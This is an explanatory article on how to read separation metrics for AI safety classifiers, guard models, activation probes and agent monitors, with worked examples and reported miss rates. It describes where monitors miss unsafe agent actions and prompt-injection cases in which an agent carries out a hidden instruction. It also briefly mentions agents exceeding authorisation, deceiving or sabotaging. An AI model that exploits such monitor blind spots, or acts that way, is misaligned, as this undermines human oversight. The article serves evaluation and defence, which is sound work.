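# How to interpret separation metrics for AI safety classifiers

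## How a safety classifier turns scores into flags

A safety classifier assesses whether text, or the behaviour of an AI model, is unsafe. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers to stop requests for help with weapons or hacking and to hold back harmful answers. Some now also use them to monitor AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or an email account, and to block actions that would delete or leak data. The classifier typically gives each example a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be for the example to be flagged.

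Developers often summarize a classifier's quality with a separation metric, which measures how far the scores of unsafe examples lie from the scores of safe ones. The metric may be a ratio of two averages, an effect size or the area under a curve. But people who rely on the classifier care about how much unsafe material it misses and how often it interrupts harmless work. Following an example from the text the classifier reads to the flag it raises helps show how closely a separation metric relates to these errors.

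### What goes in and what comes out

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to act as a safety classifier. An early one, Meta's Llama Guard, takes a written list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and judges the user's prompt and the assistant's response as separate tasks. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response falls under criminal planning.

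Llama Guard answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", which looks like a verdict with no number behind it. The number comes from one step earlier. Before a language model emits a word, it assigns every candidate a raw value called a logit, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the usual formula for turning the two relevant logits into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

In this formula, u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe". The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal and 0.88 when u is 2 higher than s. Some researchers, including Jiao and Anderson (2026) in *Agent Safety From Within*, skip the conversion and use u − s as the score. Both versions rank examples in the same order but space them differently. For example, doubling u − s from 2 to 4 raises the converted score only from 0.88 to 0.98.

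A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads another model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. Since the guarded model computes those numbers anyway, a probe costs almost nothing to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that roughly matched prompted Gemini models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a separate language model costs far more. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the computing cost.

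A probe can produce a value for every token (a word or piece of a word), so its designers need a rule for combining thousands of values into one score. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging works badly on long inputs, because harmless text dilutes the effect of a short dangerous passage. They got better results by taking the maximum of a running average. The score of a long transcript therefore depends partly on which rule the designers chose.

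Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge a transcript, the record of what a user asked and what an agent did. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that works this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a Claude model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands before the riskier commands run. The engineers remove the agent's own explanations so that they cannot bias the classifier toward approval.

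The first pass of that system returns only yes or no, so there is no score on which to set a threshold. Anthropic uses the wording of the prompt instead, instructing the first pass to "err on the side of blocking". Other researchers ask the prompted model for a number. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) request a suspicion rating from 1 to 10 and, for most of their models, average five answers.

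### Harmful content and misbehaviour

Llama Guard and its successors mostly detect harmful content, which is visible in the text. Misbehaviour by the model itself may not be visible in this way, because an action can be unsafe even when every message around it reads as harmless. Jiao and Anderson describe an agent that a user has asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review.

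Jiao and Anderson tested whether guard models detect when a tool's description makes an agent's action unsafe. They assembled pairs of transcripts with identical messages and an identical final action. Only the description of the tool the agent called differed, making one transcript in each pair unsafe. Three guard models gave the unsafe transcript the higher score no more often than chance, though they correctly ranked more than 70% of pairs that differed in harmful content. The models did represent the distinction internally, since a simple linear readout of a middle layer ordered up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly. But the distinction had faded by the final layer, which produces the verdict.

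The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a transcript contains a malicious instruction but the agent behaves well by ignoring it. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) therefore labels the agent's behaviour and the source of risk in its surroundings separately.

An experiment by Pramod and colleagues shows how much the choice of target matters. It used prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email. In the unsafe transcripts the agent carried out the hidden instruction, and in the safe ones it refused and finished the user's task. When asked about the intent of the tasks in the conversation, Gemma 4 26B scored a random unsafe transcript above a random safe one 52% of the time, which is close to chance. When asked about the agent's current action, it did so 98.5% of the time. These percentages are AUROC values, a measure of separation.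 The safe transcripts also contained the hidden instruction, so a classifier that reacts to sinister text can hardly tell the two sets apart.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it has made an honest mistake, an attacker has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The auto-mode classifier should block the action in all four cases, so its flags don't indicate motive. Other researchers try to detect motive by training probes to pick up deception or sabotage from a model's activations. It is not yet clear whether probes do this better than classifiers that read only text, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the direct comparisons so far as mixed.

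### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Suppose a developer has built a safety classifier that gives each agent transcript a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the transcript is more likely to be unsafe. The developer tests it on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe transcripts. In this example everyone agrees which are which, though in practice people often disagree. The scores are distributed as follows.

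| Score | Unsafe transcripts | Safe transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 10 | 920 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 150 | 9 |
| 0.8 and above | 800 | 1 |

Each column is a score distribution, a count of how many examples of one kind score at each level. The two distributions are far apart, but they overlap. Ten unsafe transcripts score at the lowest level, among the safe ones, and one safe transcript scores at the highest level.

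The threshold is the score at or above which the classifier flags an example. With the threshold at 0.5, every transcript ends up in one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Safe | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this table of outcomes a confusion matrix. Two rates summarise it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe examples that the classifier flags, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Many papers call the TPR recall, and some report its complement, the false-negative rate or miss rate, which is 5% here. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe examples that the classifier flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. An operating point is the TPR and FPR that one threshold produces on one population, here 95% and 1%.

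The two rates have different denominators, and neither measures precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision in the test was 950 out of 960, but it was that high only because half of the transcripts were unsafe.

Moving the threshold leaves every score as it was and changes only which transcripts lie above the line.

| Threshold | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
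| 0.2 | 990 | 80 | 99% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 10 | 95% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 1 | 80% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so TPR and FPR each fall or stay the same. The tradeoff between them varies a good deal across thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 150 more unsafe transcripts and adds nine false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.2 catches another 40 and adds 70 false alarms. Whether that second change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do, which can't be determined from the scores. Google's beginner machine learning lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that 0.5 has no special standing as a threshold, even though it looks natural on a scale from 0 to 1.

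Real systems offer this choice in different ways. The classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which screens prompts in Bangla, refuses prompts at an unsafe-score threshold of 0.43 in its research setting and 0.35 in a deployment setting meant to catch more. It sends some of the remaining prompts to review based on a separate measure of uncertainty. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "controversial", for content on which safety policies differ. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so one guard model has two operating points.

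Which Qwen3Guard mode performs better depends on the benchmark. The Qwen3Guard report compares the modes by F1, which combines TPR and precision in one number out of 100. The mid-sized model scores higher on ToxicChat in loose mode (82.8 against 69.5) and higher on Aegis in strict mode (90.8 against 76.3). The Qwen Team's average for English prompts, 89.3, uses the better mode on each of seven benchmarks. An operator who used one mode throughout would average about 86 with either.

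The trade-off also appears when a developer adds a second classifier after the first. Anthropic reports that the quick first pass of auto mode blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and caught 93.4% of a set of overeager ones. A slower second pass checks the actions the first flagged. Together, the two passes lowered the FPR to 0.4% and the TPR to 83%. The FPR comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but the TPR comes from only 52 overeager actions, so the 83% is a rough figure.

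A threshold can't separate examples that have the same score, so for some classifiers no threshold gives an acceptable false positive rate. Pramod and colleagues allowed a rate of up to 10%. When they prompted a Gemma model to judge the intent of the conversation, it gave safe injection transcripts such high ratings that even the strictest threshold flagged 63% of them. This is partly because their classifiers rate each message separately and flag the whole transcript if any message reaches the threshold, so longer transcripts have more chances of a false alarm.

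### Ranking, errors and use

A separation figure measures only whether unsafe examples tend to score higher than safe ones. It is calculated from the two score distributions before anyone picks a threshold. For the hypothetical classifier, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the figure unchanged but increases the number of missed unsafe transcripts from 10 to 50 to 200.

A classifier can rank every unsafe transcript above every safe one and still make many errors at a given threshold. If it scores every unsafe transcript between 0.8 and 0.9 and every safe one between 0.6 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.75 produces no errors, but a threshold of 0.5 flags everything, for an FPR of 100%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a milder gap between ranking and performance at a threshold. Its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, is only competitive with the best existing guard models at ranking unsafe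 examples, but it outperforms them at a fixed threshold, and the paper attributes this to a more usable score. The lead is small, with an F1 of 84.91 against 84.83 for the runner-up, WildGuard.

A classifier's operating point depends on the population it scores as well as on its threshold, so its error rates can change in use even if the classifier does not. Anthropic has published several miss rates for auto mode. The miss rate was 17% on the 52 overeager actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers a later state of the system, reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands that a research vendor had planted in paid testers' sessions, a miss rate of 11%. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate was 7% after Anthropic had used some of those attacks to strengthen the classifier. Anthropic says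 the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic".

Prompt length can change a classifier's error rates. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested the probes on long ones as well. The attention probe, an established design, raised too many false alarms on the long prompts, so the team had to change how the probe combined its token values.

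## What separation figures measure

A separation figure reduces two score distributions to one number. Each figure discards different information, so the same classifier can look excellent by one figure and poor by another.

### Ratios and differences of means

The separation ratio is the simplest figure:

separation ratio = mean unsafe score / mean safe score

If a classifier's scores average 0.9 on unsafe prompts and 0.002 on safe prompts, the ratio of the two means is 450. Suppose every safe prompt scores well below 0.5, and retraining halves those scores without changing the unsafe ones. The safe mean falls to 0.001 and the ratio doubles to 900, but a threshold of 0.5 flags the same prompts as before. Because the safe mean is the denominator, tiny changes in scores near zero can change the ratio greatly, even though few operators would set a threshold there.

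A low ratio can be just as misleading. A classifier might score safe prompts between 0.40 and 0.45 and unsafe prompts between 0.50 and 0.55. Its ratio would be only about 1.2, but a threshold of 0.47 would classify every prompt correctly.

The ratio also depends on the scale, which for a guard model may be probabilities or differences between logits. Such a difference is the log-odds of the probability:

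log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

Here are six prompts on both scales.

| Scale | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.99 | 15.6 |
| Log-odds | −4.60, −2.94, −2.20 | 0.41, 2.20, 4.60 | −0.74 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the probability scale corresponds to 0 on the log-odds scale, and both flag the same three prompts, but the ratio goes from 15.6 to a negative number. Ratios make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as weight. Zero log-odds only means that the two logits are equal, and dividing by a safe mean near zero can produce an enormous ratio of either sign.

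The difference of means is the mean unsafe score minus the mean safe score. It avoids the unstable denominator, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. But it still depends on the units of the scores. For the six prompts, it is 0.78 in probabilities and 5.64 in log-odds. It also doesn't measure how much scores vary within a class. In the narrow-band example above, a difference of 0.1 is enough for perfect classification. If scores in each class typically varied by 0.3, the two classes would overlap heavily at the same difference.

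### Distances relative to the spread

Cohen's d takes that variation into account:

d = (mean unsafe score − mean safe score) / pooled standard deviation

A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, and its square is the variance. For two classes of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. If the scores in the narrow-band example are spread evenly across each band, d is about 7, which describes the classifier much better than the ratio of 1.2 does.

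Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, doesn't change d. Converting probabilities to log-odds does, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. For the six prompts, d falls from 5.3 to 3.3. Because d pools the variation of the two classes, it also doesn't show which class varies more. On the probability scale, the standard deviation of the six prompts' unsafe scores is more than four times that of the safe scores.

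The sensitivity index d′ comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that read both images and text, defines d′ in the usual way, as the distance between the two class means divided by the standard deviation the classes share. When the classes have the same standard deviation, d and d′ are equal.

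If both distributions are also bell-shaped, d′ determines the highest accuracy a single threshold can reach. On a balanced test set, the best threshold lies midway between the means and classifies a share Φ(d′/2) of the examples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 69% when d′ is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3. Picking the unsafe member of a safe–unsafe pair is easier, and a classifier with a d′ of 1 does so correctly 76% of the time. The audit uses the gap between the two tasks as a reference for its benchmark results. However, guard models' probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1, and two classifiers with the same d can then make very different numbers of errors.

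The Fisher ratio uses the same ingredients in squared form:

Fisher ratio = (difference of means)² / (unsafe variance + safe variance)

For classes of equal size, the Fisher ratio equals d²/2. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which studies safety probes across a model's layers, reports a "standardized class separation" that is essentially the square root of the Fisher ratio, or d divided by about 1.4. Scores with a d of 3 would therefore have a Fisher ratio of 4.5 and a *Geometry-Lite* separation of 2.1, so readers need the formulas to compare numbers from different papers.

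The choice of formula also changes how large a difference looks. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, compared how well two Qwen models' embeddings separate toxic comments from harmless ones. An embedding is the vector of numbers that a model produces for a text. The Fisher ratio was 4.23 for the base model and 3.12 for the instruction-tuned one, which is 26% lower. The square root of the ratio, which is in units of distance, was only 14% lower. The silhouette score, which compares each example's distance from its own class with its distance from the other, fell by 19%. The overlap between the classes rose by about half, from 12.3% to 18.7%.

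These percentages all describe the same pair of models. The abstract attributes a loss of about 20% in separability to instruction tuning. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one had 4 billion, so the comparison can't show whether the tuning or the difference in size caused the loss.

### Overlap and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Distribution overlap is the share of the two distributions that coincides. Adding up the smaller of the two classes' percentages in each band of a score table gives an estimate. The hypothetical classifier in the previous section scored 1,000 transcripts of each kind. The smaller percentages in its four score bands were 1%, 4%, 0.9% and 0.1%, so the overlap is 6%.

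The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two classes' cumulative score distributions, which give the share of each class at or below each score. For a safety classifier, whose unsafe examples tend to score higher, this is the largest value of TPR minus FPR at any threshold. For the hypothetical classifier, this difference is 91 percentage points at a threshold of 0.2, 94 at 0.5 and 79.9 at 0.8. The largest of these is 94, so the statistic is 0.94.

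Here the overlap and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic add up to 1 because unsafe transcripts are more common everywhere above 0.5 and safe ones everywhere below it. The two don't always add up to 1. Suppose every safe example scores 0.5, while half of the unsafe examples score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The distributions don't overlap, but no single threshold catches more than half of the unsafe examples without flagging every safe one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.5, and Cohen's d is 0 because both classes have the same mean.

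Both figures depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same when the six prompts' scores are converted to another scale, provided that any bands used to estimate the overlap are converted too.

| Figure for the six prompts | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Separation ratio | 15.6 | −0.74 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 5.64 |
| Cohen's d | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Fisher ratio | 13.8 | 5.4 |
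| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0 |

If some threshold divides the classes perfectly, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 1 whether the gap between them is 0.05 or 0.8, so it does not measure how far scores could drift before errors appear. It also gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a percentage point of FPR, which may not match the harm that misses and false alarms cause the operator.

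The statistic describes the best threshold for the test data, which may not be the one in use. Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores also makes the classifier look better than it is. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* addresses this problem in its accuracy figures by choosing the threshold on half of its groups of cases and measuring accuracy on the other half. Overlap estimates depend on the width of the bands, since wide bands can hide a real separation and very narrow ones can make a small sample look perfectly separated.

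### Distances between activations

Researchers who study a model's internals start with a vector of activations for each example, often thousands of numbers long. The average vector of a class is its centroid, and a common separation figure is the straight-line distance between the safe and unsafe centroids. This distance extends the difference of means to many dimensions, so it also depends on the units and doesn't measure the spread within each class.

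*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit that combines behavioural tests of language models with measurements of their activations. Its "separation score" is the distance between the safe and harmful centroids. Zhang and colleagues draw strong conclusions from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct's score of 1.89. They infer that the model's safe and harmful examples overlap heavily, with no linear or nonlinear boundary to divide them, and that the model "cannot reliably distinguish malicious prompts from benign instructions" from its representations alone.

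The conclusion doesn't follow from the score, though it may be true. Suppose the activations in each class have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line joining the centroids. A distance of 1.89 is then about 19 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway along the line would make almost no errors if the distributions are roughly bell-shaped. If the standard deviation were 10, the classes would overlap almost completely at the same distance. The score gives even less support to the claim about nonlinear boundaries. If the harmful examples formed a ring centered on a cluster of safe ones, the centroid distance would be zero, but a circle could separate the classes perfectly.

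Comparing separation scores across models doesn't help much, because models differ in the size of their activations. If an engineer made one layer's activations 1,000 times larger and the weights applied to them 1,000 times smaller, the model would produce the same outputs, but its centroid distance would be 1,000 times as large. Gemma-3-27B-IT has a separation score of 2,998.57, nearly 1,600 times Mistral's. Its borderline examples lie 3,893 from the safe centroid, farther away than the harmful centroid is, so distances in the thousands may be normal for that model.

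Zhang and colleagues interpret Gemma's high score as a fault too, arguing that excessive separation harms judgement near the boundary between safe and harmful content. They cite Gemma's results of 71.93% on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and 39.87% on MedHallu, a test of medical hallucinations. They link Mistral's low score to its poor results on the safety benchmark Flames. But weak results at both extremes don't show that separation caused them. On the toolkit's tests of severe risks such as manipulation and deception, Mistral's overall safety rate is 69.51%, slightly above Gemma's 66.66%.

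A direct test would be to train a classifier on Mistral's activations and count its errors on new prompts. The test matters because Zhang and colleagues say that adjusting thresholds or prompts cannot fix such a model, and recommend retraining it to push the classes apart. The DeepSight diagnostic takes its name from *X-Boundary* (2025), a training method that separates the representations of harmful prompts from those of harmless prompts that look similar. That paper shows the separation in plots and also reports changes in the model's behaviour. The method cut the success rate of a multi-turn attack by more than 40%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by no more than 5%.

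Some researchers instead use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the centroids. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, but it does depend on what all the examples have in common. In *why residual streams are the wrong place to probe for safety*, Cappelli reports a "6.2x gain" in separation from reading a different part of the model Phi-3-Mini. The cosine distance was 0.0632 in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and 0.3924 in the output of one component of a layer. The post lists gains of 2.0 to 3.9 times for other models.

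A larger cosine distance doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. For example, two centroids at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every coordinate of every example shrinks that distance to less than 0.005, but a linear probe can still separate the examples as well as before. A component shared by all prompts in the residual stream could lower Cappelli's figure in the same way. The evidence is also thin. The post's code compares only eight harmful prompts with eight benign ones, the post gives no error rates, and the forum LessWrong rejected it under its rule against text that relies on language models.

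Google's *AMS* scanner checks whether a downloaded model still has its safety training, using a separation figure that accounts for the spread within each group. According to its documentation, AMS runs 16 pairs of contrasting prompts through the model for each safety concept, finds the direction that joins the two groups' centroids, and calculates Cohen's d along that direction. A model with a d above 3.5 passes, and one below 2.0 gets the most serious warning.

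Google's launch post, *Introducing AMS* (2026), writes these values in σ and describes separations of 4–8σ as "high statistical confidence". That wording confuses two meanings of σ. In particle physics, chance alone would very rarely produce a "five-sigma" result, and more data can strengthen it. In AMS, σ is the typical variation among prompts, and a value of 5σ measured on a few prompts can be very imprecise. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), a research paper on the scanner, reports 95% confidence intervals with a median width of 3.4σ, almost as large as the pass mark. The researchers also set the cut-offs using 13 of 14 model configurations, graded the one left out, and repeated this for each configuration. They graded 10 of the 14 correctly.

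Separation figures of this kind measure how clearly a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not whether the model refuses the harmful ones. The preprint *AMS* (2026) noted that DarkIdol, a model advertised as uncensored, had unexpectedly passed, and suggested that the label might be wrong. The research paper gives DarkIdol a very clear separation of 5.45σ, but finds that it complied with harmful requests 97% of the time.

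### Searching for a signal

Separation figures are more useful for deciding which parts of a model to examine. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) wanted to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably in languages such as Bengali and Thai. They first looked for "safety neurons", individual units that respond differently to harmful and harmless queries. They kept a neuron if its Cohen's d was above 1, or if the difference between its mean responses to the two kinds of query was more than two standard deviations above the average for its layer.

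Liang and colleagues use d only to select neurons for editing. They added it because a few extreme queries can produce a large difference of means, though a neuron with that problem can still qualify under the other rule. They don't claim that the neurons form a working detector, and they report no detection error rates. A neuron with a d of 1 would make a poor detector. With bell-shaped distributions, the activations would overlap by 62%, and the best threshold would classify only 69% of a balanced set correctly.

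Editing neurons selected by Cohen's d reduced the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer from Llama-3.2-1B from 28.3% to 17.5% across eight languages, as judged by Qwen3Guard. Selecting neurons by the weights of a trained probe instead reduced the share further, to 14.9%. Cohen's d was good enough for finding neurons worth editing, but probe weights worked better in this test.

Comparing layers is another reasonable use of separation figures, since the model, prompts and formula stay the same. In an undergraduate thesis, Xu used a signal-to-noise ratio to compare responses in which a small Llama model refused a harmful request with responses in which it complied. The ratio peaked at 0.275 in layer 9, which makes that layer promising for a detector but doesn't show how many errors the detector would make. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language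 Models* (2026) also trains a linear classifier on the best layer and tests it on tasks such as detecting toxicity and prompt injection. For choosing a layer, d is usually safer than raw centroid distance, because activations often grow from one layer to the next.

A separation figure can also show whether a signal weakens on new data. *Geometry-Lite* trains probes on six benchmarks and divides their standardised separation on a seventh by their separation on the original six. This "held-out/train separation ratio" is different from the ratio of mean scores. A value near 1 means the classes are about as far apart on the new benchmark, and a lower value means the separation has shrunk. Because the formula uses the absolute difference between the means, a probe that wrongly scored safe examples higher than unsafe ones on the new benchmark could still get a value near 1. *Geometry-Lite* uses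 the ratio only to analyse results afterwards.

Strong separation may have little to do with safety. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* measured how well directions in the activations of the language model OLMo separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions at different points in training. The separation was already high at the earliest checkpoints, when the model had learned very little. Differences in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts could explain this. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) recommends checking whether response length or simple style features separate the classes just as well.

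That paper also gives an example of a real signal that is too weak to use as a filter. It scores responses by their position along a direction between safe and unsafe examples, and calls such scores "diagnostics, not filters". The scores rank responses better than chance, but with the threshold set to let through about 5% of unsafe responses, the method rejected at least 90.5% of the safe responses in the BeaverTails dataset.

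## Why a large ratio can hide many errors

A mean mostly describes typical examples, but a classifier's errors come from unusual ones: unsafe examples that score low and safe examples that score high. The separation ratio is especially insensitive to misses. If a classifier gives 40% of unsafe examples a score near zero instead of a high one, the unsafe mean falls by about 40%, and so does the ratio. Tiny shifts in safe scores can change the ratio much more.

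### A worked example

Suppose a safety classifier produces only three different scores.

| Score | Unsafe examples | Safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 60% | none |
| 0.95 | none | 2% |

The two means and their ratio are:

mean unsafe score = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.540

mean safe score = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.020

separation ratio = 0.540 / 0.020 = 27

A classifier with a ratio of 27 may still often confuse the two classes. Three scores give only four possible operating points, so it is easy to check them all.

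| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or lower | 100% | 100% |
| Above 0.001, up to 0.9 | 60% | 2% |
| Above 0.9, up to 0.95 | 0% | 2% |
| Above 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

An operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 1% must set the threshold above 0.95, where the classifier catches nothing. The 2% of safe examples that it gets wrong score higher than every unsafe example, so any threshold that catches an unsafe example also flags that 2%. An operator who accepts an FPR of 2% still misses 40% of unsafe examples. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag the ordinary safe examples, which have the same score.

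Correcting one kind of error at a time shows how loosely the ratio is related to the errors. If the 2% of safe examples scored 0.001 like the rest, the ratio would jump from 27 to 540, but the classifier would still miss 40% of unsafe examples. If instead every unsafe example scored 0.9, the classifier would miss none at a threshold of 0.5, but the ratio would rise only to 45. The classifier would still catch no unsafe examples at an FPR of 1%.

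Cohen's d is also misleading here. If both classes had bell-shaped scores with equal spread, the d of 1.6 would mean a TPR of about 23% at an FPR of 1%, but the actual TPR is zero.

### The same argument in medicine

Medical statisticians have long made this argument about the odds ratio. In their field a marker is anything measurable about a person that may indicate a disease, such as a gene variant or the level of a protein. Researchers compare people who have the disease (cases) with people who don't (controls), and for a marker that is either positive or negative they report:

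odds ratio = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

The top half is the odds that a case tests positive, and the bottom half is the odds that a control does. Epidemiologists consider an odds ratio of 3 strong. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, asked how well a marker of that strength would sort individuals if 10% of controls tested positive. The answer takes three steps:

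1. Of every 100 controls, 10 test positive and 90 test negative, so a control's odds of testing positive are 10/90, or 1/9.
2. The odds ratio is 3, so a case's odds are three times as high, or 1/3.
3. Odds of 1/3 mean one positive case for every three negative ones, so the TPR is 1/4, or 25%.

The marker misses three cases in four. *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004), the journal version of the paper, calls such a marker "a very poor classification tool".

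The calculation can also start from a desired TPR and give the false alarms that come with it. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) does this for markers that find 80% of cases. The table gives their results, along with the figure for an odds ratio of 3.

| Odds ratio | Controls mislabelled when the marker finds 80% of cases |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% |
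| 3 | 57% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 50 | 7% |

Even an odds ratio of 50, which geneticists rarely if ever see, leaves a false-positive rate that would be too high for screening healthy people. The same odds ratio can also come with very different error rates. Jakobsdottir and colleagues point out that a marker with an odds ratio of 50 could detect 55% of cases and mislabel 2.4% of controls, or detect 97.6% of cases and mislabel 45% of controls. Pepe and colleagues give an invented example of a marker with an odds ratio of 507 in both men and women. It detects 97% of cases among men and 94% among women, but its false-positive rate is 6% among men and 3% among women. Screening with this marker would therefore send healthy men for unnecessary follow-up at twice the rate of healthy women.

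Strong statistical significance doesn't guarantee few errors either. Jakobsdottir and colleagues combined three gene variants associated with macular degeneration, an eye disease, into a single score. Two of the variants had odds ratios of about 3 and p-values around 10⁻¹³, so their associations with the disease were very unlikely to be due to chance. But a threshold on the score that found 74% of cases also mislabelled 31% of controls.

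The odds ratio of a positive-or-negative marker compares the odds of a flag in each class, while the separation ratio compares mean scores, so none of these odds ratios carries over directly. The two are easiest to compare when a classifier outputs only 0 or 1. The mean score of each class is then the share of that class with a score of 1, so the separation ratio equals TPR divided by FPR. The marker with an odds ratio of 3 has a separation ratio of 25% divided by 10%, or 2.5. The two markers with an odds ratio of 50 have separation ratios of about 23 and 2.2.

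A single number can't determine two error rates. With scores of 0 and 1, a separation ratio of 27 is consistent with a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 3%, but also with a TPR of 2.7% and an FPR of 0.1%.

Researchers still have this dispute over polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many DNA variants on a person's risk of a disease. In *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (2023), Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues converted the published figures for 926 scores into detection rates. With the threshold set to flag 5% of people who stay healthy, the scores would flag an estimated median of 11% of those who become ill.

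Developers of polygenic risk scores often report the ratio of the odds of disease in the top fifth of scores to the odds in the bottom fifth. This ratio is about 3 for a typical score, but it would have to be 2,284 for the score to find 80% of cases at a false positive rate of 5% (Hingorani, 2025, *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*). Comparing the extremes also leaves out the middle of the distribution, where most cases occur. For one breast cancer score, women in the top 3% accounted for only 10% of cases.

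The same conversion makes some advances look smaller. A new version of a score for coronary artery disease raised the odds ratio per standard deviation from 1.49 to 1.73, which its developers described as a significant improvement. Hingorani calculates that detection at an FPR of 5% rose from 11% to 14%.

### Reasoning and polarised scores

The worked example's classifier gives nearly every example an extreme score, including those it gets wrong. Some real guard models behave similarly, especially when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested language models classifying text either directly or after writing out their reasoning. In both conditions, the score was the relative probability of the verdict word "Unsafe".

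The safety tests covered prompts from four benchmarks and model responses from five. The team tested eight models without further training: two Llama 3 models, three Qwen2.5 models, and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1). They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a dataset of safety labels with written reasoning. The fine-tuned classifier's average results were as follows.

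| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning made the classifier more accurate at the default threshold but far worse at catching unsafe text when few false alarms were allowed. Both can happen because accuracy counts an error the same whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99. With reasoning, the classifier flagged 15.3% of safe examples at a threshold of 0.5. Reducing that to 1% means raising the threshold until nearly all of those examples fall below it. Many of them scored close to 1, as did most of the unsafe examples it had caught, so the higher threshold removed the correct flags as well.

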